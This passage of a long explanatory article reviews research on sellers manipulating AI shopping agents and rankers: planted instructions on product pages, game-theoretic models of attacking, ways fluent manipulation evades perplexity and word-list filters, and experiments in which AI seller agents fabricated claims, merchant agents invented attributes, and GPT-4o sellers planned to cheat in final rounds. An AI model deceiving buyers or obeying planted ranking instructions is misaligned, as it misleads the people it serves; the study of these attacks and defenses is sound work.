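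The audit also gives a reason to take results from small models seriously. Visitors to Gemini without an account got Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite by default, one of Google's cheaper models. Chen and colleagues found that cheaper models were often easier to influence than stronger ones from the same company. For example, attacks succeeded 20.1% of the time on DeepSeek V4 Flash and 9.1% on V4 Pro. People who use a free assistant may therefore be less protected than tests of a company's best model suggest.

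A test from late November 2026 comes closer to a purchase. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports that nine models completed 6,156 Christmas shopping runs and bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of them. Claude Opus never bought it. The result is a warning that some recent models can fall for a poor offer, but the 37% is a purchase rate, not the effect of the fake deal. Measuring that effect would require subtracting how often the models bought the same product without the deal. The number of runs is also weak evidence of how widely the result applies. The runs average 684 per model, but if they repeated only a few deals, the rate could be very different for other deals.

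Live assistants can send shoppers to dishonest sellers. In 2026, Android Authority reported that shoppers had lost money after ChatGPT recommended fake shops. Scammers had copied the website of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe retailer that went into administration in January. In November, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* described assistants steering people toward online shops created by scammers. Neither report measures how often this happens. An assistant may also recommend a copied shop because it looks like the real one, even if the shop contains no text aimed at the AI.

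Live shopping agents also make many mistakes that have nothing to do with manipulation. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in a test by the payments company Visa, agents failed nearly half the time at tasks such as buying a television. So if an agent buys the $199 Elm for someone who wanted a cheap coffee machine, the seller's text may not be the cause.

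## What happens when many sellers optimize at once

Most experiments so far change one listing and leave its rivals unchanged. But if a rewrite helps the Elm, the sellers of the Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood can rewrite their listings too. The gains then largely cancel out, and in some tests with planted instructions, every seller ended up worse off than if nobody had used them.

### A fixed number of places

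In a ranked list of ten products, the average rank is always 5.5, whatever the sellers write. If the Elm rises three places, other products must fall by a total of three places. A method that all ten sellers adopt therefore has an average gain of zero, though some products may still rise if the method suits them better.

Puerto and colleagues tested this by raising the number of sellers who adopted an edit in each list from one to ten. They used their two best edits, the added summary and the combined style edits, on retail goods and video games, with GPT-4o mini as the ranker. The average gain per adopter fell steadily as more sellers joined in, and it approached zero when all ten had adopted the edit. For the summary in retail, the gain started at 0.36 places. Any other method would also have ended near zero, mostly because one seller can move up a list only if another moves down.

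Sellers may keep adopting an edit even as its gains disappear. A simple model shows why. Suppose the edit gives a product an extra 4-percentage-point chance of beating each rival that lacks it, and no advantage over rivals that have it. In a list of ten with k adopters, the average changes in places are

adopter's gain = 0.04 × (10 − k)

non-adopter's loss = 0.04 × k

In this model, adopting improves a seller's position by 0.36 places, however many rivals have already adopted. A lone adopter ends up 0.36 places above where it started. When nine of the ten sellers have adopted, each is only 0.04 places above its starting position, while the holdout is 0.36 places below and can recover the full loss by adopting. Once all ten have adopted, they are back at their starting positions and have paid for the edits.

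Buyers might still benefit. If all ten sellers add their machines' real brewing times, no seller gains on average, but the ranker can match machines to buyers better. The test measured only the machines' rankings, so it can't show whether the matches improved.

### When both sellers lose

Suppose the Elm and the Dogwood compete for the same buyers, and each seller decides every month whether to optimize its listing for the AI. The table shows invented monthly profits in thousands of dollars.

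| | Dogwood's seller holds back | Dogwood's seller optimizes |
|---|---|---|
| **Elm's seller holds back** | Elm 3, Dogwood 3 | Elm 0, Dogwood 5 |
| **Elm's seller optimizes** | Elm 5, Dogwood 0 | Elm 1, Dogwood 1 |

Game theorists call a seller's payoff T if only that seller optimizes (here 5), R if neither does (3), P if both do (1), and S if only the rival does (0). Optimizing is dominant, meaning better whatever the rival does, when T > R and P > S. If R > P, both sellers are worse off when both optimize than when neither does. A game that meets all three conditions is a prisoner's dilemma.

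This can only happen if the sellers' combined profit shrinks, here from 6 to 2. Reshuffling the ranking doesn't shrink it, since one seller's loss is the other's gain. But combined profit can fall because optimizing costs money, or because competing manipulation makes the recommendations worse and buyers stop following them. If optimizing were free and did no damage to the recommendations, both sellers would end up back at 3.

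### Four products and up to four attackers

Nestaas and colleagues looked for such a dilemma in their 2024 tests of live assistants. They asked Bing Copilot and three models on Perplexity to choose among four invented products, and planted instructions to the AI on none, some or all of the product pages. The assistants generally favored products whose pages contained planted instructions. But as more pages contained them, the assistants recommended all the products less often than when no page did.

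The researchers conclude that a seller has an incentive to attack no matter how many others already do. They base this on a comparison of attackers with non-attackers in the same list. But a seller deciding whether to attack needs to know how much attacking would change its own recommendation rate. The paper's charts include a number for each additional attacker that seems to be this change, although the text doesn't define it. The table gives those numbers in percentage points.

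| Assistant | First attacker | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | 0 | +32 | +28 | −16 |
| Perplexity's default model | 0 | +26 | +41 | −5 |
| Mistral Large | +18 | +29 | +28 | −32 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −5 | +17 | −7 | −99 |

If this reading is right, attacking wasn't always the better choice. The last holdout would have lost a little by joining in with Perplexity's default model, and almost everything with Claude 3 Opus, which often refused to recommend anything when it found several attacks. Some of these sellers would therefore attack and others would hold out.

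However, recommendation rates may understate sellers' incentive to attack. The first attacker's rate on Bing could not go any higher, but its attack still pushed rivals out of the answer. A shopper who sees one recommendation instead of four is probably more likely to buy that product. On Perplexity, when a model recommended only one book, it was nearly always one with planted instructions.

In the researchers' test of news plugins, Claude 3 Opus normally chose one that described itself as a neutral collection of sources. A single attacker could override that preference, but when several attacked, Claude went back to the neutral plugin or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the neutral plugin, so each of the others still had a reason to attack, even though the model chose them less often overall when several attacked. Sellers have less reason to attack if a model responds to conflicting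 manipulation by choosing an honest alternative.

Sellers who don't optimize their text can suffer too. In a test that included real books, all the books did worse when three invented books carried planted instructions than when only one did. But the number of books also rose from four to seven, so ordinary competition could explain part of the drop.

### Whether sellers can agree to hold back

Two sellers who compete only once in the coffee-machine game should both optimize. Sellers who compete month after month can punish each other, which makes restraint possible. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, works out when restraint is worthwhile.

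In Hu's model, two identical sellers split a market worth 1 in each round. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, the sellers split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its value, because the recommendations have become less useful. The average payoffs are:

- T (attacking alone) = 1/2 + p/2 − c
- R (mutual restraint) = 1/2
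- P (mutual attack) = 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c
- S (holding back alone) = 1/2 − p/2

Each seller holds back until the other attacks, and then attacks forever. Patience is measured by δ, the value today of a dollar earned in the next round. Permanent restraint is worth R/(1 − δ), while attacking is worth T now and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

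With the coffee-machine profits, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At that level of patience, restraint is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6, and attacking is worth 5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 6. More patient sellers earn more by holding back.

Putting Hu's payoffs into the formula gives

δ ≥ (p − 2c)/(p + (1 − β)p²)

A higher attack cost makes restraint easier. If half of attacks succeed and β is 0.4, raising the cost from 0.05 to 0.15 lowers the threshold from 0.62 to 0.31. Restraint is also easier when mutual attack does more damage, because the punishment is worse.

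The effect of the success rate is less obvious. The next table uses Hu's formula with a cost of 0.05 and a β of 0.4, for sellers whose δ is 0.6.

| Share of attacks that succeed | Patience needed for restraint | What these sellers do |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.56 | Hold back |
| 50% | 0.62 | Attack |
| 20% | 0.45 | Hold back |

When every attack succeeds, neither seller wants to attack first because the losses from mutual retaliation would be too large. At a 50% success rate, both attacks succeed in only a quarter of rounds, so retaliation does much less damage, while a lone attacker still expects a good profit. At 20%, the profit is too small to justify the cost. A shop that installs a filter and cuts the success rate from 100% to 50% could therefore lead sellers to start attacking.

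Some partial defenses may also have no effect. If sellers can choose how strong an attack to build, the most profitable attack in this example succeeds about 56% of the time, so a defense that caps success at 70% doesn't change their choice. Even pushing the success rate close to zero may not be enough if weak attacks are almost free. Hu therefore suggests penalizing attempts whether or not they succeed, which raises c.

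These outcomes are possible in the model, but the real values of p and c are very uncertain. Hu converts the average ranks reported for StealthRank, a method Hu helped develop, into success rates of 0.80 to 0.95. Nimase and colleagues found much smaller effects for that method under their shared protocol, and a high average rank doesn't necessarily mean a high chance of taking the whole market. For costs, Hu divides the $15 to $450 that Pfrommer and colleagues spent on model use by an assumed profit of $1,000 to $100,000. The resulting values of c range from 0.00015, which is practically free, to 0.45, which is high enough to remove nearly all temptation to optimize.

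The model also assumes that each seller can see whether the other attacked. In a real shop, the Elm's seller might notice only that its machine has dropped in the recommendations, which also happens by chance. Hu treats perfect visibility as the most favorable condition for restraint and expects noisy signals to make restraint harder. In a category with hundreds of sellers, some of them impatient or about to leave the market, sellers seem unlikely to hold back for long unless the shop enforces it.

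### Whether the rewriting ever stops

Even if every seller optimizes as much as it can, they could reach a point where none gains from another rewrite. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, July 2026) proves that this must happen under certain conditions. Its model concerns publishers competing for citations in AI-written answers, but their incentives resemble those of sellers competing for recommendations.

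The model treats each text as a point in a space where similar texts are close together. The AI's answer is also a point, a weighted average of the texts it uses and what the platform already knows. Each publisher wants its text to be close to the answer but pays for moving away from its original:

payoff = share of the credit − λ × distance from the original text

λ sets the penalty for departing from the original. Publishers revise one at a time, and each revision must be an improvement for the publisher who makes it, though not necessarily the best one available. Whether the process converges depends on how the platform divides the credit and how many texts it uses.

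| How the platform divides credit | It uses every text | It uses only the texts closest to the question |
|---|---|---|
| All to the text closest to the answer | May have no stable point | May have no stable point |
| Exponentially larger shares for closer texts (softmax) | Can go on forever | Can go on forever |
| Shares that rise in a straight line with closeness | Always settles | No guarantee |

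The proof for the straight-line rule uses a potential function, a single number for the whole market. Whenever a publisher revises its text, this number changes by exactly as much as that publisher's payoff. If publishers revise only when they gain more than some small amount, each revision raises the number by more than that amount. The number has an upper limit, so the revisions must eventually stop.

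The guarantee fails when the platform picks only some of the texts, because a small revision can push another text out of the selection and change the answer abruptly. This matters for shopping, where the model usually reads only the candidates that a search selected. When an agent buys a single item, its choice is also closer to the winner-takes-all rule than to the straight-line one.

The process can settle even without a guarantee that it will. Dekel and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each setting, with five publishers and up to 1,000 rounds. When the platform used all the texts, the process almost never settled under the winner-takes-all rule, but it always settled under the softmax rule at the moderate sensitivity they chose. The proof that the process can go on forever under the softmax rule requires publishers' shares to be more sensitive to closeness than they were in these simulations.

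An unstable market can be better for users. In most of the simulations that varied how much weight the answer gave to publishers' texts, the unstable winner-takes-all rule produced more relevant answers and citations. Publishers were worse off under that rule because they had to make more extreme revisions. As a group, they can only lose from rewriting, since their shares of the credit always add up to one. The model's main weakness is that it uses a simple average in place of a language model, so the proofs don't show how a real assistant would respond to rewritten text.

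### Twenty rounds of imitating the winners

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, used real language models to simulate what repeated optimization does to the texts themselves. They took texts from all six C-SEO Bench domains (three kinds of products and three kinds of questions), with 20 queries per domain and five to ten texts per query. Every round had three steps:

1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the texts for each query in five random orders.
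2. A statistical model compares the top 10% of texts with the rest on 25 features, such as length, readability and the number of citations, and selects the five most strongly associated with ranking success.
3. GPT-5.4-mini rewrites about 29% of the other texts, chosen at random, to bring those five features closer to the winners' averages. Its instructions tell it to preserve the facts.

The researchers ran 20 rounds and repeated the simulation five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the texts for accuracy, completeness and usefulness at the start and every five rounds. Its scores correlated moderately with those of human reviewers (0.58).

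Rewritten texts were bound to resemble the winners more closely on the selected features, so the researchers tested whether texts closer to the winning style were also better. Spearman's rank correlation between quality and closeness to that style fell in all six domains, by 0.018 for books, 0.107 for web questions and 0.068 on average.

Average quality scores didn't generally fall; they hardly changed in several domains and rose in retail. One possible explanation is that sellers can apply a winning style to poor texts as easily as to good ones, so the style becomes a weaker sign of quality even though the texts are no worse.

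Repeated rewriting might have weakened the correlation regardless of its aim. To test this, Gao and colleagues reran the simulation in three domains with randomly chosen features as the target. The table shows the correlation before the first round and after the last.

| Domain | Rewriting toward the winners | Rewriting toward random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 0.096 → 0.097 |
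| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 0.009 → 0.023 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 0.221 → 0.185 |

The correlation fell further in all three domains when the texts imitated winners, which suggests that the ranking incentive caused most of the decline. Retail gives the clearest comparison because the two versions started at nearly the same level. In debates, the random version started close to zero, so it had little room to fall. The control also used only three runs per domain.

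The effect is small in absolute terms. Even before any rewriting, the correlation between a retail text's quality and its closeness to the winning style was only 0.11. The researchers didn't correlate quality with rank itself, so the result doesn't show that buyers were getting worse recommendations. The texts also didn't become much more alike overall. In retail, their average similarity fell slightly, from 0.731 to 0.720.

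The simulated creators were more honest than some real sellers would be. In an audit of 3,472 rewrites, a separate model found fabrication in only 3.4%. A market where sellers compete by inventing reviews could lose quality much faster.

CHASE also leaves out much of a real market, including a search step, personalization, shopper feedback and purchases. Creators get an unusually clear view of what the ranker rewards, but they don't plan ahead or anticipate their rivals, although an AI agent acting for a seller might. The ranker never changes, whereas a real shop could retrain the model or rewrite the prompt if it noticed that the style the ranker favors was becoming less informative.

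## Markets in which AI agents write the listings

The simulated creators in CHASE had instructions to preserve the facts, but a vendor that leaves its listing to an AI agent may give it only a goal. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026; a different team from StealthRank's) tested this by telling seller agents to get their products chosen more often, without mentioning honesty or exaggeration. The agents added claims in every market. Buyers came to little harm with four of the five models tested, but with the fifth they chose little better than at random.

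### Ten real tools with known abilities

The products are data tools, which AI agents call when they need information from a website. Ten tools competed to supply Amazon data and ten to supply Instagram data. All came from the Apify store, an online marketplace for such tools. The researchers used the most popular results of a search for each platform's name, so some tools matched the buyers' questions poorly. The Amazon group had two tools for product details, three for search results, two for bestseller lists, two for reviews, and a database of sellers' contact details.

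Each question asked for one field about one target, such as the price of a particular product. Each platform had 30 targets and 12 fields, making 360 questions. Before opening the market, the researchers ran every tool on every target and recorded the results. The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of the questions, the second best could answer 83%, and four tools could answer none. An agent that picked tools at random would succeed 28% of the time on Amazon and 35% on Instagram.

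Each round had four steps:

1. For every question, a buyer agent reads the ten descriptions in a new random order and calls one tool. It sees no ratings, sales figures or vendor names, and all tools cost the same.
2. The researchers check their records to see whether that tool returns the answer.
3. Each seller agent receives all ten descriptions, the number of times buyers chose each tool, and accurate information about its own tool, including a real sample of its output.
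4. The seller agent keeps its description or writes a new one of up to 300 characters.

The buyers were Claude Code and Codex, and the sellers ran on five models. Pairing each buyer with each seller model on two platforms gave 20 markets. Each market had one round with the vendors' original descriptions and 19 rounds with rewritten ones. The buyers made 166,320 choices, including those in four repeat runs.

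### Claimed, unsupported and overclaimed fields

Suppose a tool's description lists four fields:

| Field in the description | In the sample the seller saw? | Targets for which the tool returns it | Unsupported? | Overclaimed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Yes | 30 of 30 | No | No |
| Rating | Yes | 24 of 30 | No | No |
| Stock level | Yes | 9 of 30 | No | Yes |
| Brand | No | 0 of 30 | Yes | Yes |

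Of the four fields claimed in this description, one is unsupported and two are overclaimed. A field is unsupported if it is missing from the output sample the seller saw, and overclaimed if the tool returns it for fewer than half of the targets.

The seller had some reason to believe that its tool returns stock levels, but no reason to mention the brand. Tang and colleagues therefore use unsupported claims to measure honesty and overclaimed fields to measure accuracy. The honesty measure is imperfect because the sample covers only one target, and a field missing from it might appear for other targets.

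Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the claimed fields in every description, although it was also one of the seller models. A second judge, Claude Opus 5, agreed with 97% of its decisions on a random sample of Amazon descriptions and 99% on Instagram. Both judges found the same large gap between the seller models.

### Four mild outcomes and one severe one

The number of claimed fields grew in all 20 markets. The table covers the last five rounds of each market, with ranges showing the lowest and highest runs. The best tool's share is an average over the two buyers.

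| Who wrote the descriptions | Unsupported claims per Amazon description | Buyers' success, Amazon | Best tool's share, Amazon | Buyers' success, Instagram | Best tool's share, Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors (before any rewrite) | 0.5 | 87–89% | 63% | 74–80% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 | 91–92% | 70% | 78–92% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.5–0.7 | 83–94% | 49% | 89–92% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 89–94% | 47% | 90–93% | 43% |
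| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.6 | 87–90% | 21% | 75% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.0–4.9 | 26–34% | 11% | 40% | 16% |

The first four models mostly added fields that appeared in their own samples, but their descriptions became less accurate because some of those fields were missing for most targets. On Amazon, overclaimed fields rose from 0.4 per description to between 0.9 and 1.6. But listing fields by name also helps buyers match a question to a tool, and buyers' success ended higher than it started in 11 of the 16 markets with these sellers.

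The Gemini sellers listed fields that their samples didn't contain and copied the most popular descriptions. In one Amazon round, the descriptions of six tools began with a sentence copied from the product tool's description. Buyers then chose the first tool in the list for 61% to 79% of questions, compared with 8% to 25% in the other markets. The list order was random, so their choices were effectively random too. Averaged over both buyers, success on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%.

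Listing order also affected buyers' choices in a separate experiment on pairs of tools. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave both tools in a pair identical descriptions. Two small OpenAI models picked the first-listed tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the second.

The database of sellers' contact details shows how much false claims could increase sales. It couldn't answer any of the 360 questions. In the market with Gemini sellers and Claude Code as the buyer, it had no sales until its agent began describing it as a tool for product details. Buyers then chose it up to 53 times per round. The agent twice went back to an honest description, and sales stopped both times. With the other four seller models and the same buyer, the database had an honest description and no buyers at the end of the run.

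Good sellers can lose sales even when buyers are little affected. The best tool's share fell by at least ten percentage points in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the seller on Amazon, the best tool ended with 90% of Claude Code's choices but only 8% of Codex's. Codex's success fell only from 89% to 83%, because another tool could answer most of the same questions. A marketplace that tracked only buyer satisfaction might not notice that its best seller had lost nearly all its sales.

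Each model ran in its own developer's agent software, so the differences can't be attributed to the model alone. Because all ten sellers in a market used the same model, the experiment doesn't show how one dishonest seller would affect a market of restrained ones, or whether the others would copy it.

### The effect of one sentence

The researchers reran two Amazon markets for ten rounds with different instructions. In one version, they added a sentence telling sellers to describe only what their tools return. In another, they told sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being selected. The table shows averages for rounds 5 to 9, with Claude Code as the buyer.

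| Seller model | Instruction | Unsupported claims per description | Buyers' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Original | 3.9 | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Asked for accuracy | 0.8 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Stressed revenue | 5.4 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original | 0.5 | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Asked for accuracy | 0.6 | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Stressed revenue | 0.5 | 92% |

The Gemini sellers could write accurate descriptions. The effect is large, though each new instruction had only one run. However, the vendor writes the instruction, and a vendor that gains from inflated claims has little reason to ask for accuracy.

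### Why free claims lose their meaning

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when it is free to send, it doesn't bind the sender to anything, and the receiver can't check it. The tool descriptions are cheap talk from the buyer's point of view.

Suppose four of ten tools return stock levels, and at first only those four claim to. Buyers who need stock levels can rely on the claim. The other six sellers can then win some of these buyers by making the same claim, and nothing stops them. Once all ten make it, a tool with the claim has a 40% chance of returning stock levels, the same as a tool picked at random. Buyers then have no reason to consider the claim, and no seller would gain by dropping it.

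Game theorists call this outcome a babbling equilibrium. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, every cheap-talk game has one, and no informative outcome is possible if the receiver has two possible actions and the sender always wants the same one. Each tool seller is in that position because it wants the buyer to choose its tool, whatever the tool can do.

Cheap talk can be informative in other settings. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that it generally works well and the view that nobody should ever believe it. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008), in *Clearly Biased Experts*, show that even an openly biased expert can be credible when comparing several qualities. If the Elm's seller says that the machine is better for milky drinks than for black coffee, the sentence can be informative because the praise comes with a concession. Lipnowski and Ravid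 (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, find that a sender who always wants the same thing gains credibility by making its self-serving information less precise. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) shows that some of these outcomes disappear when the sender's preferences change slightly.

The markets with Gemini sellers ended up close to the babbling outcome, but for a different reason than in the theory, where buyers discount sellers' claims because they understand the sellers' incentives. These buyer agents started every question in a new session, so they couldn't learn from earlier results. They chose by position because the descriptions had become too similar to tell the tools apart.

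The other four models did not behave as predicted. The prediction assumes that sellers will make any claim that gets them chosen, and the contact database shows that a false claim could get a useless tool chosen. Yet these sellers mostly claimed only what their evidence supported, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so even when its instruction stressed revenue. The most likely reason is that training has made these models reluctant to state things they have no evidence for, which deters lying much as a penalty would. They may also not have realized that lying would be profitable, since they had no memory of earlier rounds. But the Gemini sellers had no memory either, and within three rewrites their unsupported claims exceeded the highest level in any mild market.

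Outside tool markets, models also differ in how often they make false claims. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents with an incentive to deny customers something they were entitled to. The researchers first checked that each model knew about the entitlement. No model was told to lie, and the rate of false claims varied substantially between model families.

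### Models trained to win sales

The sellers in *Toolflation* used models without further training, but a company could also train a model on what sells. El and Zou (2025) tried this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon electronics, with instructions to stay true to the product description. GPT-4o mini simulated 20 customers who chose between two pitches for each product, and the researchers trained the models on the winning pitches. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments.

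El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Those two figures, both for Llama, come from different training methods:

| Llama's training | Gain in win rate over the untrained model (points) | Pitches with misrepresentation | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.28% | – |
| Winning pitches only | 6.3 | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Winning pitches and comments | 5.9 | 2.60% | 14.0% |

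The 14% is a relative increase, equal to about three more misleading pitches in the test set of 1,024 products. The untrained model's count varied by more than that between repeated checks. When the simulated customers had demographic profiles instead of short biographies, the same method raised misrepresentation from 2.44% to 3.58%, or about 12 more pitches. The evidence that training for sales makes pitches less honest is therefore suggestive, and the effect in this test was small.

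Human participants also preferred the trained Llama's pitch, choosing it in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou note that training with simulated customers may work even better if the eventual buyers are also AI agents.

### Merchants told to beat a rival

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, found much more fabrication. They used real catalogues from 3,350 brands, gave each merchant agent only some of a product's true attributes, and had it write a listing in competition with others. They counted an attribute as fabricated if the agent added it and the product's full record didn't support it.

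When the prompt stressed winning or matching a rival, 63% to 80% of the added attributes were fabricated, depending on the model and the kind of pressure, even though the prompt also asked for honesty. Fabrication remained common under six different wordings of that request. The most effective wording warned that lying would damage the merchant's reputation. It lowered fabrication to 48% with GPT-4.1 mini and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but two open models still fabricated 72% and 81% of the attributes they added.

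These percentages can't be compared directly with the counts in *Toolflation*, because they leave out the true attributes that the merchants repeated. The merchants also had to guess in order to add anything, whereas the tool sellers had a real sample of output. The merchants' prompts applied more pressure, and their models were older. Any of these differences could explain why a request for honesty worked so much better with the Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers.

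Merchants rarely fabricated claims when their product was distinctive, but did so far more when many merchants offered nearly the same thing. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a listing padded with fabricated claims over an honest one for the same product at least 95% of the time.

Yang and colleagues then simulated a platform that can't check claims and sees only customer complaints, some of them mistaken. It lowers a merchant's reputation by

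penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the complaint rate, τ is an allowance for mistaken complaints, r is the merchant's current reputation, and c and λ set the penalty's severity. The penalty is harsher for trusted merchants because buyers are assumed to scrutinize them less. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, but only 89% of them without the allowance.

The penalty reduced a dishonest merchant's sales, but by itself it hardly changed what the agents wrote. To change more, they needed an automatic note, sent when their score fell, suggesting that they reconsider whatever had caused the drop. When the note stayed in memory, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points for the two open models and by 17 to 34 points for the other two. A platform therefore can't assume that a seller agent will fabricate less just because it is losing sales.

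### A deposit that makes lying expensive

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, designed a market where dishonesty earned sellers the most from the start. GPT-4o played both sellers and buyers of simulated goods, and buyers learned a product's true quality only after paying. At fixed prices, a seller earned $4 for honestly selling a high-quality product, $1 for honestly selling a low-quality one, and $6 for selling a low-quality product as high-quality.

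When only buyer ratings restrained the sellers, they misrepresented an average of 45.8 sales per run, about 13% of the total. That is far less than immediate profits alone would predict, so ratings or GPT-4o's own restraint must have had some effect. But when asked about their plans, all the sellers described plans to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them.

In a second version, sellers could put down a deposit of $8 on a high-quality claim. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and receive the deposit if the claim was false. If buyers challenge a share q of false claims, a seller who puts a deposit on a false claim earns 6 − 8q on average. Honest sellers earn more when q exceeds 1/4. Sellers could still lie without a deposit, but buyers could see that there was none.

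Misrepresented sales fell to 14.0 per run, or 3% of the total, and both sides were better off. The deposit helped less when messages to the sellers described a price war, with 8.0 misrepresented sales compared with 9.8 under ratings alone. Each condition had five runs, and the counts varied widely.

### From data tools to coffee machines

*Toolflation* gives the strongest evidence of these experiments on harm to buyers, because the researchers knew what every product could do. But its buyers had much less information than a shopping agent usually has. In the ABxLab experiments, GPT-5 and o3 mostly followed star ratings when ratings differed, so ratings might have kept them away from a useless product even if its description matched the best product's. Prices, photos and familiar brands would also help an agent tell products apart. A description of several thousand characters leaves more room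 than one of 300 for both real differences and made-up claims.

The mismatch between product and buyer was also unusually large. A contact database listed as a source of product details is like a packet of paper filters listed as a coffee machine, and a shop's category labels or photos would probably expose the false listing. Smaller exaggerations are more likely to succeed. In Wang's experiment, praise never led the two OpenAI models to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, but it raised GPT-5.4 nano's choices of a tool with too low a numerical limit from 16% to 51%. An agent shopping for an espresso machine might likewise reject a drip machine despite its seller's praise, but still buy an Elm whose water tank is too small.

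Claims about consumer products can be harder to verify than claims about data tools. A platform can run a tool and publish a verified record of what it returns, but it can't easily test whether every coffee machine lasts five years. Buyers would complain about a false durability claim only long after the sale, if they still remembered what the listing had promised.

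## Detecting manipulated listings

A shop can run every listing through a filter and then demote, remove or restore the ones that look manipulated. Two rates describe how well a filter works. The detection rate is the share of manipulated listings it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest listings it wrongly flags. The detection rate means little by itself because a filter that flagged every listing would have a perfect one.

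### Unlikely words and sales words

The oldest of these filters looks for gibberish. It measures perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it))

Here N is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/30, the perplexity is 30. Jin and colleagues measured about that for ordinary Amazon listings, and between 1,000 and 2,000 for their optimized strings. Their invented reviews stayed close to the level of ordinary listings.

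A filter that measures the perplexity of a whole product description can miss a short manipulative string. Adding 20 tokens with a perplexity of 2,000 to 280 tokens with a perplexity of 30 raises the perplexity of the whole text only to about 40. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which tested perplexity filters on harmful chatbot requests, therefore also tried a version that checks ten tokens at a time and flags the text if any ten-token window scores too high. This version can flag an honest text because of one unusual window. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, and a part number in a product listing might too.

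Filters that flag text with high perplexity miss fluent manipulation. In GEO-BENCH, the sales passages and all the effective rewrites had lower perplexity than the descriptions they replaced. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) found the same problem with passages planted to spoil the answers of AI search systems. On a set of financial texts, the planted passages averaged a perplexity of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for the honest ones. Flagging text with unusually low perplexity instead would have penalized some of the most reliable sources.

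Word lists catch a different kind of text. Tang and colleagues, the team behind StealthRank, measured both signals with Llama-3.1-8B as the ranker:

| Added text | Perplexity | Texts with a listed sales word |
|---|---|---|
| Plain string search | 2,449 | 3% |
| StealthRank | 76 | 43% |
| Tree search with ranker feedback | 35 | 73% |

A shop that filtered only for sales words would miss most of the gibberish, which rarely contains them, and a shop that filtered only for high perplexity would miss most of the fluent sales talk, which has low perplexity.

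The word list in GEO-BENCH has 24 words and 54 phrases, such as "best" and "top choice". It flags 6% of unaltered descriptions on average, but none in two of the five datasets and 20% in C-SEO Bench, which includes news and debate articles. Sellers can also use such words without meaning to. The drafting model in the tree search had instructions to avoid promotional words, but 44% of its passages still contained one.

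### Length and harmful content

Yu and colleagues compared several simple filters on 1,152 mock analyses and invented reviews written with CORE. They set any adjustable thresholds on separate data, aiming to flag at most 1% of honest texts.

| Filter | Mock analyses caught | Invented reviews caught | Honest texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, ten tokens at a time | 2.8% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
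| Word patterns, the researchers' own | 79.2% | 70.5% | 14.2% |
| Word patterns from the CORE paper | 88.9% | 34.4% | 19.6% |
| More than 3,437 characters | 87.2% | 80.2% | 1.1% |
| Safety classifier | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

A safety classifier looks for harmful content, and praise for a car-engine hose is not harmful. The word patterns did better because the mock analyses are written in numbered steps, but honest listings also contain words like "first" and "step", for example in assembly instructions.

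The length check works surprisingly well because CORE's texts are long. It would be a poor rule for a real shop, since it could flag honest descriptions well within the 5,000 characters that OpenAI suggests, and dishonest sellers could get past it by writing less. When Yu and colleagues cut the attacks to the length of honest descriptions, the check did no better than guessing.

### Asking a language model to judge

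An LLM judge is a language model that reads a listing and scores how manipulative it is. Nimase and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, whether each description contained content meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. For a fair comparison with the word list, they set the judge's threshold so that it also flagged 6% of the originals.

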